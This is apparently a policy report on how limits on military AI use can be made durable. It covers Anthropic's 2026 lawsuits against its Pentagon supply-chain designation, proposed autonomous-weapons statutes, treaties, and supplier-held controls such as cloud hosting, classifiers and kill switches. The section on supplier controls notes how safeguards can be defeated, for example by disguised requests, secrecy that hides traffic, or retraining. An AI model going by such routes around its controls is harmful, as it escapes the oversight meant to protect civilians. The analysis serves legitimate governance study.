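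A supplier that did discover a breach might be unable to prove it. In a dispute between the Navy and two contractors over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the contractors' defence depended on secrets about stealth technology. The Supreme Court decided in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that if secrecy prevents a court from resolving such a dispute, the parties stay where they were before they sued. A supplier seeking damages over a classified weapon would therefore get nothing if secrecy kept the court from resolving its claim.

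Nobody else is well placed to sue. People outside a contract can enforce it only if the parties meant to give them that right, and courts rarely infer this from a government contract. Someone who suspects that the military has used AI to track them also needs evidence to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and rights groups who feared surveillance, because they could not show that the government was watching them or was certain to. A civilian abroad who survives a strike may never learn that a model helped select the target or what its supplier's contract required.

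Enforcement is therefore left mainly to the supplier, which is also a company that wants the Department's business.

### Anthropic's lawsuits

The government's treatment of Anthropic shows how severe the penalties can be for a company that refuses to give up its usage limits. Anthropic's two lawsuits challenge those penalties and do not ask a court to enforce the limits. The company filed two because Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to an appeals court.

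| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| What Anthropic challenged | The public orders of 27 February and the designation under a 2010 procurement law | The designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
| Early ruling | Measures suspended on 26 March | Suspension refused on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Department, 2–1, 25 September |
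| Latest known position | Still in effect in late September | Rehearing requested on 13 October; no decision by mid-November |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic fitted this description. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed the company about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for unrelated work, and Lin found that the law gave him no power to do that.

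The government's explanation also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After the company presented evidence that it could not access a model once the Department had installed it, the government argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin noted that the Department and its cloud providers test every new model before use, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a poisoned update.

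This was a major victory, but it did not extend to the usage limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Department is free to choose its AI vendor, and its order does not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic. The ruling protects a supplier from punishment for speaking, but a customer that dislikes the supplier's terms can still leave.

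The appeals court was much less sympathetic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Huamani reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised work. The judges also rejected the free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech. If that distinction holds, a supplier may criticise the Department in public but could still be excluded for its position in the negotiations.

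Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her objection is strong because a saboteur hides its actions, whereas Anthropic had told the Department which uses it would not accept and had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

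The best counterargument is about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that a system will work, but this is a better argument against limits built into a model than against a contractual promise like the one imagined here, which gives the supplier no way to interrupt an operation.

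The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work.

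Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Department, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

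Anthropic had an interest in estimating its losses high, though the government offered no evidence against the estimate. The actual losses were probably much smaller, because Lin suspended the measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April, it cited a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". But few suppliers are as rich as Anthropic, and a smaller one might go out of business before it could win in court.

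Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that companies might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. Publicity is one of the few ways a supplier can apply pressure when a court can award it only money.

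Neither court has decided what would happen if a supplier sued over a promise the Department had already made. Such a supplier would have a better legal position than Anthropic, which was defending its existing limits in talks over new terms, but its commercial position would be much the same. It would have to weigh the chance of winning damages several years later against the defence business it could lose as soon as it complained.

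## Limits set by statute and treaty

A supplier would be better protected if someone other than the Department had to agree before a limit could change. An *anchor* is anything outside the customer's sole control that keeps a safeguard in place when the customer's policy changes. Statutes and treaties are the most formal anchors, and in 2026 there were steps towards both for autonomous weapons.

### What changes when Congress writes the rule

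A president who wants to loosen a limit set by statute needs a majority in Congress to change it. He can loosen a directive himself, and Congress can stop him only by passing a law, which he can veto, so his opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. Congress often fails to agree, and when the limit is in a statute, that failure keeps it in place.

A statute also gives auditors a firmer standard to audit against, as the inspector general's findings on the civilian-protection centre showed. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only "non-statutory requirements", so it could not waive a testing requirement enacted by Congress.

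If Congress banned a military use of AI, a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would gain that limit without renegotiating, because the use would no longer be lawful. OpenAI's bar on directing autonomous weapons would also cover more cases if a law required human control. Even if OpenAI is right that its contract locks in the law as it stood at signing, the Department would still have to obey the new statute.

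A statute can still be reinterpreted, and executive-branch lawyers are the first to decide what it means. It may also allow waivers, and secrecy can hide a breach. The civilian-protection centre lost most of its staff while the law that created it was in force.

Defence statutes are also easier to amend than most, because Congress passes a new National Defense Authorization Act every year. Basumallik and colleagues describe it as one of the few bills Congress treats as "must-pass". The Act can repeal existing limits as easily as it can add new ones. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would end a requirement for the Government Accountability Office to review missile defence programmes and repeal a group of reporting duties.

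### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved that bill on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill's framework for autonomous weapons and military AI largely follows legislation from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted the framework into the base text, so it had support from both parties.

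The framework would permit autonomous weapons, and it urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Reed and Coons bill appears to be the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, whose official title lists "maximizing autonomy" before review and verification.

The table tests each main item by asking whether the duty is in the statute's own words or depends on customer policy.

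| Item | Where the duty comes from | What the Department could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The statute, in the directive's words | What is "appropriate" |
| Commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | The statute | Whether a decision before launch is enough |
| Operators can supervise, intervene, stop the system and take manual control | The statute | How closely anyone has to watch |
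| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The statute | What is adequate |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | The statute | Much of the detail, and who may read the records |
| The system complies with law, treaties, rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy" | Partly customer policy | Its own policy and rules of engagement |
| Senior officials review the weapon | The statute, based on the 2023 directive | Possibly, whether to waive the review |
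| Weapons meet set criteria for verification and testing | The statute | What is "sufficiently robust" |
| A repository tracks failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The statute | What counts as a near miss |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | The statute | Very little |

Only one item in the statute explicitly refers to Department policy. As Liang quotes it, the reference has no date, so it would cover later versions of the policy. But the reference matters less here than in OpenAI's clause, where outside rules define the whole limit, because the statute's other duties would remain if the Department abolished its policy on autonomous weapons. While the policy was in force, a unit that ignored it would also be breaking the law.

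The more common weakness is vague wording. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". As under the directive, a commander could supply that judgment before launch, so the bill would not prohibit all autonomous killing, though it seems to. Putting the phrase in statute would make it much harder to delete, but officials could stretch its meaning as easily as before.

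The duty to allow for supervision and shut-off is more specific, and it may be the largest change. The 2023 directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The committee's text would seem to rule out such a weapon, because it requires every covered system to have some method of intervention or termination. However, the text governs design more clearly than use. A drone with a working abort link might comply even if its operator was watching 40 others. It is also unclear what the text would require once an enemy jammed the link.

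Codifying senior review would protect it from the rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered, as long as the statute itself specifies the stages and the officials. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver process. On one reading, waivers would end because a statute overrides a directive. The Department could argue that Congress was adopting the existing process, including waivers, and that the existing duty to report waivers implies they will continue. Congress could settle this with a sentence in the final act.

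The text makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". OpenAI's contract names no one responsible for this. But Hegseth has halved that office's staff, so it may lack the people to do the work even with a statutory duty to do it.

Records and an incident repository would help investigators reconstruct a forbidden use, though they could not stop one. The inspector general or a congressional committee could check whether a person had chosen the targets. Suppliers would benefit less because many of the records would be classified.

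The nuclear provision is the clearest prohibition in the framework, but it is narrow. It forbids AI to make the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not forbid AI to choose nuclear targets or interpret warnings of an attack. The military would give up little, since the Department had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for these decisions. A statute would still bind a later administration, which might otherwise drop that promise.

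Bloomberg Tax reports a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Liang considers the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

### The House version and the stand-alone bills

The House committee's text would instead require the Department to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of enactment. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to include "requirements to preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force", with procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and terminate it.

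The Department would therefore still write the rule, and could revise everything except the one subject Congress required it to cover. The word "existing" may also limit the effect, because it preserves whatever responsibility commanders already have without defining it. Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, proposed in the House in July 2026, would put a similar idea into permanent law by requiring "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". The Department would again decide what "appropriate" means.

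The strictest of the Senate bills is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. It says the Department may not "develop, procure, field, or employ an autonomous weapon system", and then lists exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against fast or massed attacks, and target only equipment
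- systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles
- non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment

Under the directive, senior officials may approve a weapon that falls outside the exempt classes, but Gillibrand's bill would make such a weapon illegal unless Congress permitted it.

Even this bill depends partly on customer policy. Its exception for non-lethal weapons requires them to comply with Department of Defense Directive 3000.03E, another document that the Department can rewrite. Excepted weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both weaknesses are in the exception, not in the prohibition itself.

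Gillibrand's bill also goes further than the 2023 directive by covering AI that recommends targets. That would include a language model that compiles strike lists, which is probably a more likely use of a commercial model than flying a drone. The bill would class this kind of AI as "high-consequence" and require written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Department would normally have to give the armed services committees 15 days' notice before first deploying each category of application. In extraordinary circumstances, it could give notice up to 48 hours afterwards.

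The bill's surveillance terms are also harder to evade than those in OpenAI's March amendment because they name specific acts, such as to "query, correlate, analyze" information about a person to track them. The bill has exceptions, including one for specific and credible threats to the Department's people or property.

Under the bill, information would flow mostly from suppliers to the Department. Suppliers of the most important models would have to report security incidents, such as stolen model weights or poisoned training data, within 72 hours, and newly found vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The reporting section does not require the Department to tell a supplier how it has used a model.

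Two other Senate bills differ mainly in scope. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* is the source of the phrase in its title and applies it to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to weapons. But it defines the use of force as kinetic, which leaves out cyberattacks. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, while Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, the "or" would include a weapon that only identifies targets by itself and waits for a person to choose among them.

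These bills came mainly from Democrats in a Republican-controlled Congress. They lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could introduce them again. Their main effect so far has been on the committee's framework, which took substantial portions from Kelly's bill.

### Where the defence bill stood in December 2026

The committee's bill stalled in the full Senate on 14 July, when a vote to begin considering it failed 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Ending debate on that step takes 60 votes. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, which Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

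On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Both houses still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The bill also covers water projects, forests and the State Department, which gives members reasons to vote for it that are unrelated to weapons.

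Several sections in the procurement and research parts of the final text deal with autonomy, but none sets a general limit on autonomous weapons. They cover standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels, and the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports.

That does not show whether negotiators kept the Senate framework, because the Senate Armed Services Committee had grouped it with the cybersecurity, data and AI provisions, which belong in another part of the bill. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final wording might differ substantially from both committees' drafts. The framework was therefore still a proposal on 8 December, and no supplier could rely on it yet.

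### Limits on spending

Congress can also forbid the Department to spend money on a particular activity. Since January 2011, the annual defence acts have barred the Department from using its funds to bring prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. President Obama wanted to close the prison and objected to the ban in writing, but he signed the acts and left office with the prison open. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would extend this ban and three related ones.

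This ban has outlasted most of the rules on strikes and landmines, although Congress has to keep renewing it. Spending limits are strong because almost every military activity needs money and officials can be penalized for spending it unlawfully. An administration can still violate them. In 2014 the Obama administration sent five Guantánamo prisoners to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Defense Department had spent the money illegally, but the exchange stood.

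A similar clause could deny funds for fielding any autonomous weapon that had not passed senior review. It would apply regardless of what the directive required, but its sponsors would have to win a vote on it every year.

### The decision in Geneva

International talks have moved much more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

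The decision therefore sets a timetable but no limits yet. The experts' work should end in late 2028, more than a year after OpenAI's two-year agreement is due to expire. Any binding text would take effect only after enough countries ratified it, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent before it bound the United States. The forum also works by consensus, so any major military power can hold out for weaker wording.

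Unlike an American statute, a treaty could also limit other countries' weapons, which would partly answer the objection that restraint only helps rivals. But the countries most worth binding may not join.

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing countries are asked to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems properly, and to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

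The declaration creates no legal duty, so breaking it would not make a use unlawful under an "any lawful use" contract. Its text has also proved easy to change. The first version said that countries should keep human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States and its partners left that sentence out of the version they issued nine months later, in November 2023. The declaration may still help, because officials who abandon a promise to allies have to explain themselves diplomatically, but a supplier can't enforce it in court.

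### How Finland left the landmine treaty

Countries can also leave binding treaties. Finland joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines in 2012 and had destroyed its stock of more than a million mines by the end of 2015. Russia, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Finland, never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finnish leaders decided that they might need mines again.

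Finland's government announced its plan to leave the landmine treaty on 1 April 2025. Parliament approved it in June by 157 votes to 18, and Finland notified the United Nations on 10 July. The treaty requires a departing country to explain its reasons and wait six months, so the ban ended for Finland on 10 January 2026. The process took a little over nine months, whereas Hegseth's landmine memorandum took effect on the day he signed it.

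Humanitarian groups and some fellow members also criticised Finland, and it had to plan for new mines because it had destroyed its old ones. Destroying them may have been the strongest part of the commitment, since a government can reverse a vote much faster than it can rebuild an arsenal. Software has no close equivalent, because a ministry that deletes a model can usually get another copy.

The treaty is strictest about leaving during a war. If a country is in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict ends. Ukraine could not leave in time to use mines lawfully against Russia, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for. This suggests that even a well-drafted exit rule may not restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake.

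Finland's case is still some evidence in favor of treaties. The ban lasted 13 years there, and ending it took a public debate, a parliamentary vote and months of notice, which would have given a supplier plenty of warning. A US withdrawal might give less, because presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress.

### The case against fixing limits in law

Basumallik and colleagues, who favour more oversight by Congress, warn that restrictions written into law can be too rigid or quickly become outdated. Gillibrand's bill, for example, permits supervised automatic defences on ships with people aboard, but generally not on uncrewed ships, which the 2023 directive exempts from senior review. If the Navy came to depend on uncrewed escorts, it would need a new act of Congress to defend many of them this way.

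Congress also works slowly compared with AI companies, which release new models many times a year. A test that suits current systems may be useless for the next generation. This is a good reason to keep technical methods out of statutes, but a weaker reason to leave out rules about people, such as a requirement that an operator be able to stop a weapon, because that requirement does not depend on which model the weapon uses.

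Basumallik and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the risk: keep a power to waive parts of the rule, or let the rule expire after one or two years unless Congress renews it. Both would weaken the rule. An expiry date puts the burden back on the limit's defenders, because the limit would lapse if Congress did nothing. They may lose ground in a similar way under NSPM-11's yearly reviews. The Guantánamo bans show that a temporary rule can last for more than 15 years, but a stable majority supported those bans, and it is unclear whether one would support limits on autonomous weapons.

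The hardest objection is that rivals may not accept the same limit. The Senate Armed Services Committee introduces its bill by warning of "an axis of aggressors including China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea". If one of them fields weapons that keep choosing targets after losing contact, an American force that needs a working radio link could lose battles to it. Congress might then repeal the limit, but perhaps only after the losses had begun.

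The strength of this objection depends on the limit. Realistic tests and a working shut-off also protect American troops, so giving them up would not obviously help the United States win. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons does not become a disadvantage just because another country takes that risk. The objection is much stronger against a general ban on autonomous weapons, especially where jamming is heavy or attacks arrive faster than people can respond. Commanders would press for exceptions in those cases, and a law that already allowed some of them would be more likely to survive a war.

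## Limits the supplier controls

A supplier that keeps some control over the AI system can enforce a limit without help from Congress, even after the customer drops that limit from its policy. How long the limit lasts depends on whether the customer can take over that control or buy another company's model.

### What each control can stop

In the earlier example, an invented defence ministry drops its rule requiring an operator to approve each drone attack. The contract contains only a floating reference, so a commander who now wants a model to choose targets alone would not breach it. The supplier could still obstruct this in several ways.

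| Control | How it could stop the commander | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The supplier operates the servers and won't connect them to the drones | The ministry has its own copy |
| Training | The model declines to choose targets | Requests that hide their purpose, or retraining |
| Filters and monitoring | Software blocks target selection when no person is involved | Secrecy rules that hide the traffic from the supplier |
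| Cleared staff | An engineer sees the plan and objects | The ministry withdraws the engineer's access |
| Suspension | The supplier stops the service | A contract that forbids it, or a competitor's model |

Where a model runs matters mainly because it determines who operates it. A supplier that hands over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may never learn how the customer uses them. Cloud hosting does not guarantee that the supplier can see how the model is used either. Cloud companies hosted Claude for the Department, but Anthropic could not see the prompts or access the model once it was installed.

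Limits trained into a model go wherever it goes, but the model usually has only the information the user provides. A request to rank 12 vehicles by how likely they are to carry missiles looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer or a drone will act on it. Suppliers also adjust this training for military customers. Anthropic said in June 2025 that its government models refuse less often when handling classified material.

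Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. A supplier can update them much faster than it can retrain a model, and they can look for patterns across many requests. For example, if thousands of target rankings were each followed within a second by a new command to a drone, that would suggest nobody was checking the rankings. But the supplier has to be able to see the traffic, and on a classified network the customer largely decides who can see it.

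Staff with security clearances could supply the context that software lacks. OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". That phrase does not mean that the researchers approve each use, and the published contract language gives them no power to stop one. Secrecy rules may also prevent them from telling what they have seen to the uncleared managers who decide whether to enforce the contract.

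Suspension is the least selective control. It would stop the commander's attack, but also everything else the ministry does with the model, perhaps including the defence of its own troops. A supplier would hesitate to do that over one forbidden use. In this example it might not even have the right, because it can't use a power to terminate for breach when the customer has changed its policy without breaching the contract.

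### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI relies heavily on restricting where its models run. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer. Its agreement covers only the cloud, so OpenAI concludes that the Department cannot use its models to power such weapons.

The argument works for a weapon that must keep fighting after it loses contact. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link, and most drones then drift off course or crash. A drone that has lost its link also cannot use a model running in a distant data centre.

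But the same paper undermines the argument for weapons that stay connected. In it, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that the lethal decision is made in the software that commands the drones. This software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike, and they expect it will soon do so with no human operator in the loop. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

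Suppose 40 drones send video over a working radio link to a large model in a data centre. The model picks out three missile launchers and assigns a drone to each, without a person approving the targets. Simple software on board, of the kind that already recognises targets in Ukraine, guides those drones for the last few hundred metres, so the large model never leaves the data centre. It may take five seconds to choose a target, which is too slow to steer a drone around a tree but quick enough to select a parked vehicle.

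The CSIS paper urges the military to adopt autonomy faster and is not a criticism of OpenAI. Its definition is a proposal for the revised Directive 3000.09, and the authors concede that people still read the existing category as meaning the drone or munition. They also write that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that is autonomous from end to end on the device itself. This helps OpenAI less than it might seem, because if weapons with their own capable models are still rare, militaries may be more likely to use commercial models with connected weapons.

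Cloud-only deployment excludes one important class of weapons, those that must operate without a connection. Software can still direct connected weapons from a thousand kilometres away. OpenAI's red line against directing autonomous weapons covers that use, but to enforce it OpenAI has to rely on its safety stack and on a contract clause that applies only where another rule requires human control.

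The boundary between cloud and edge can also change. Cloud companies sell portable servers for ships and forward bases, and a contract that allowed "cloud" use without defining "cloud" might cover them. OpenAI describes the deployment as cloud-only, but the contract language it quotes does not include that term, so outsiders can't tell how binding the restriction is or how the parties could change it.

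The agreement also does not cover OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company released two in August 2025, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. They handle only text and are less capable than OpenAI's best systems, so they would be poor at finding targets by themselves. But if a military ran one on its own hardware, none of the controls in the table would apply except the model's training, which the military could try to undo.

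### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its own terms against an Israeli military customer. On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had been running since 2022, and much of the data was in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the calls had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza.

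Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It hired outside lawyers to investigate a press report about the Israeli defence ministry's use of its services. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

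Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and the company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. This selective cut partly answers the objection to suspension, because a supplier that sells separate services through separate accounts can withdraw some without disabling the rest. That would be harder with a single model that a military uses for many tasks.

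Unlike a clause that defers to the customer's policy, Microsoft's terms set a limit that held regardless of Israeli policy. Microsoft did not need to show that the unit had broken an Israeli rule, and no change to those rules would have restored the service.

The case is much less encouraging as an example of preventing harm. The system had run for about three years before Microsoft acted, and journalists prompted it to act, rather than its own monitoring. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said it did not look at the customer's content during the later investigation and relied on its own business records. That respected the customer's privacy, but it also shows that a cloud company may know little about what its servers hold.

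The unit also had time to prepare. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, seven weeks before the cut-off, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft couldn't stop the surveillance by ending its own part in it.

Israel had less power over Microsoft than the US government has over an American AI company. The US government is a much larger customer, writes the laws that govern the company, and threatened in February 2026 to use emergency powers against Anthropic. By that summer, it was also trying to ensure that no supplier could withdraw services from it as Microsoft had from Unit 8200.

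### NSPM-11 and the off switch

NSPM-11, which ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, also addresses suppliers' controls on AI systems that US forces depend on for their missions. Section 2(c) tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

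Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, summarises the demand as no "kill switches" in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* likewise takes it to mean that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own. Both apply the words about government approval to disabling a system as well as modifying it. The sentence could also be read more strictly, to mean that approval matters only for modifications and that a company is forbidden to have any means of switching a system off.

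Section 2(c) concerns what a supplier is *able* to do, so a promise never to use an off switch might not be enough. Whoever runs a cloud service can physically stop it, so applying the section strictly would push the Department towards holding its own copies of models on servers it controls. The supplier would then lose all of its location, monitoring and suspension controls.

OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with this. The company says it has full discretion over its safety stack and can run and update classifiers. If it noticed the commander's drones and added a filter to block them, it would prevent a use of the system and arguably modify the system. OpenAI's best answer is that the Department approved the safety stack when it signed the agreement, three months before the memorandum. Whether that approval covers every later filter would depend on unpublished terms.

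Trained refusals are less open to challenge, because the government can test a model before accepting it and a refusal present from the start is not later interference. But section 2(c) also asks for "steerable" systems, and the White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. An agency could cite this provision to reject a model that declines too many military tasks, or to demand a version that declines fewer.

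Under section 3(b), agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This also applies to subcontractors, and Claude reached users of the Maven targeting system through a subcontract.

The order's text is narrower than Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* suggests when it describes the order as applying to any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Section 2 does not state that suppliers must permit every lawful use, and a single refusal is not a repeated pattern. A company that negotiated a written prohibition, but kept no technical means of enforcing it, could argue that it had complied fully. The prohibition would still conflict with Hegseth's separate instruction to put "any lawful use" into the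 Department's contracts.

The section also adds less legal power than its tone suggests. The government could already end most contracts for its own convenience. Termination for default is worse for the supplier, which may have to pay for a replacement, but the government can use it only if the supplier has failed to do what the contract requires. A presidential memorandum cannot turn conduct that the contract allows into a breach.

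An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year if the agency's relationship with a supplier is necessary for national security, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify whether the agency can renew it. Breaking Defense connects this provision with the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, which reportedly continued while the rest of the Department was removing Claude. If so, a good enough model gives its maker some bargaining power even after a public break with the customer.

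### How far the government has carried it out

The memorandum binds agencies, not companies, so officials have to write its requirements into contracts. Jessica Tillipman told Breaking Defense in June that she was waiting to see what the new termination policy "looks like in a clause". In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring also expected contract requirements to follow.

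No standard clause on disabling or altering military AI had become public by early December. The Department issued contract templates for AI on 20 October, but they implement the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), which describes the templates, does not mention off switches. Most individual contracts are secret, so some may already contain such terms.

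No termination under section 3(b) is publicly known either. The Department was already removing Claude because of a separate measure, its supply chain designation of Anthropic. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the work, estimated that about 90 per cent of classified use had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven users had moved months earlier.

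That migration may have weakened suppliers' controls more than anything in the memorandum. The Department took a little over six months to replace most uses of a model that had been deeply embedded in classified systems. Michael said some Maven users preferred the new versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He has an obvious reason to praise the replacements, but even if they were slightly worse, a supplier that threatens to withdraw now has to assume that the Department can manage without it. NSPM-11 reinforces this by directing agencies to speed up the adoption of models from several vendors.

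Elsewhere in the government, the General Services Administration (GSA) expanded its agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, giving federal agencies a 40 per cent discount on use of Claude with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. This doesn't contradict section 3(b), which covers national security systems, but it seems inconsistent with Trump's announcement in February that every federal agency would stop using the company's products.

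### The irrevocable licence

GSA had meanwhile tried a different way of removing suppliers' limits. On 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic, it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for the AI contracts it arranges, mainly for civilian agencies. The clause would have required a contractor to grant the government an "irrevocable" licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

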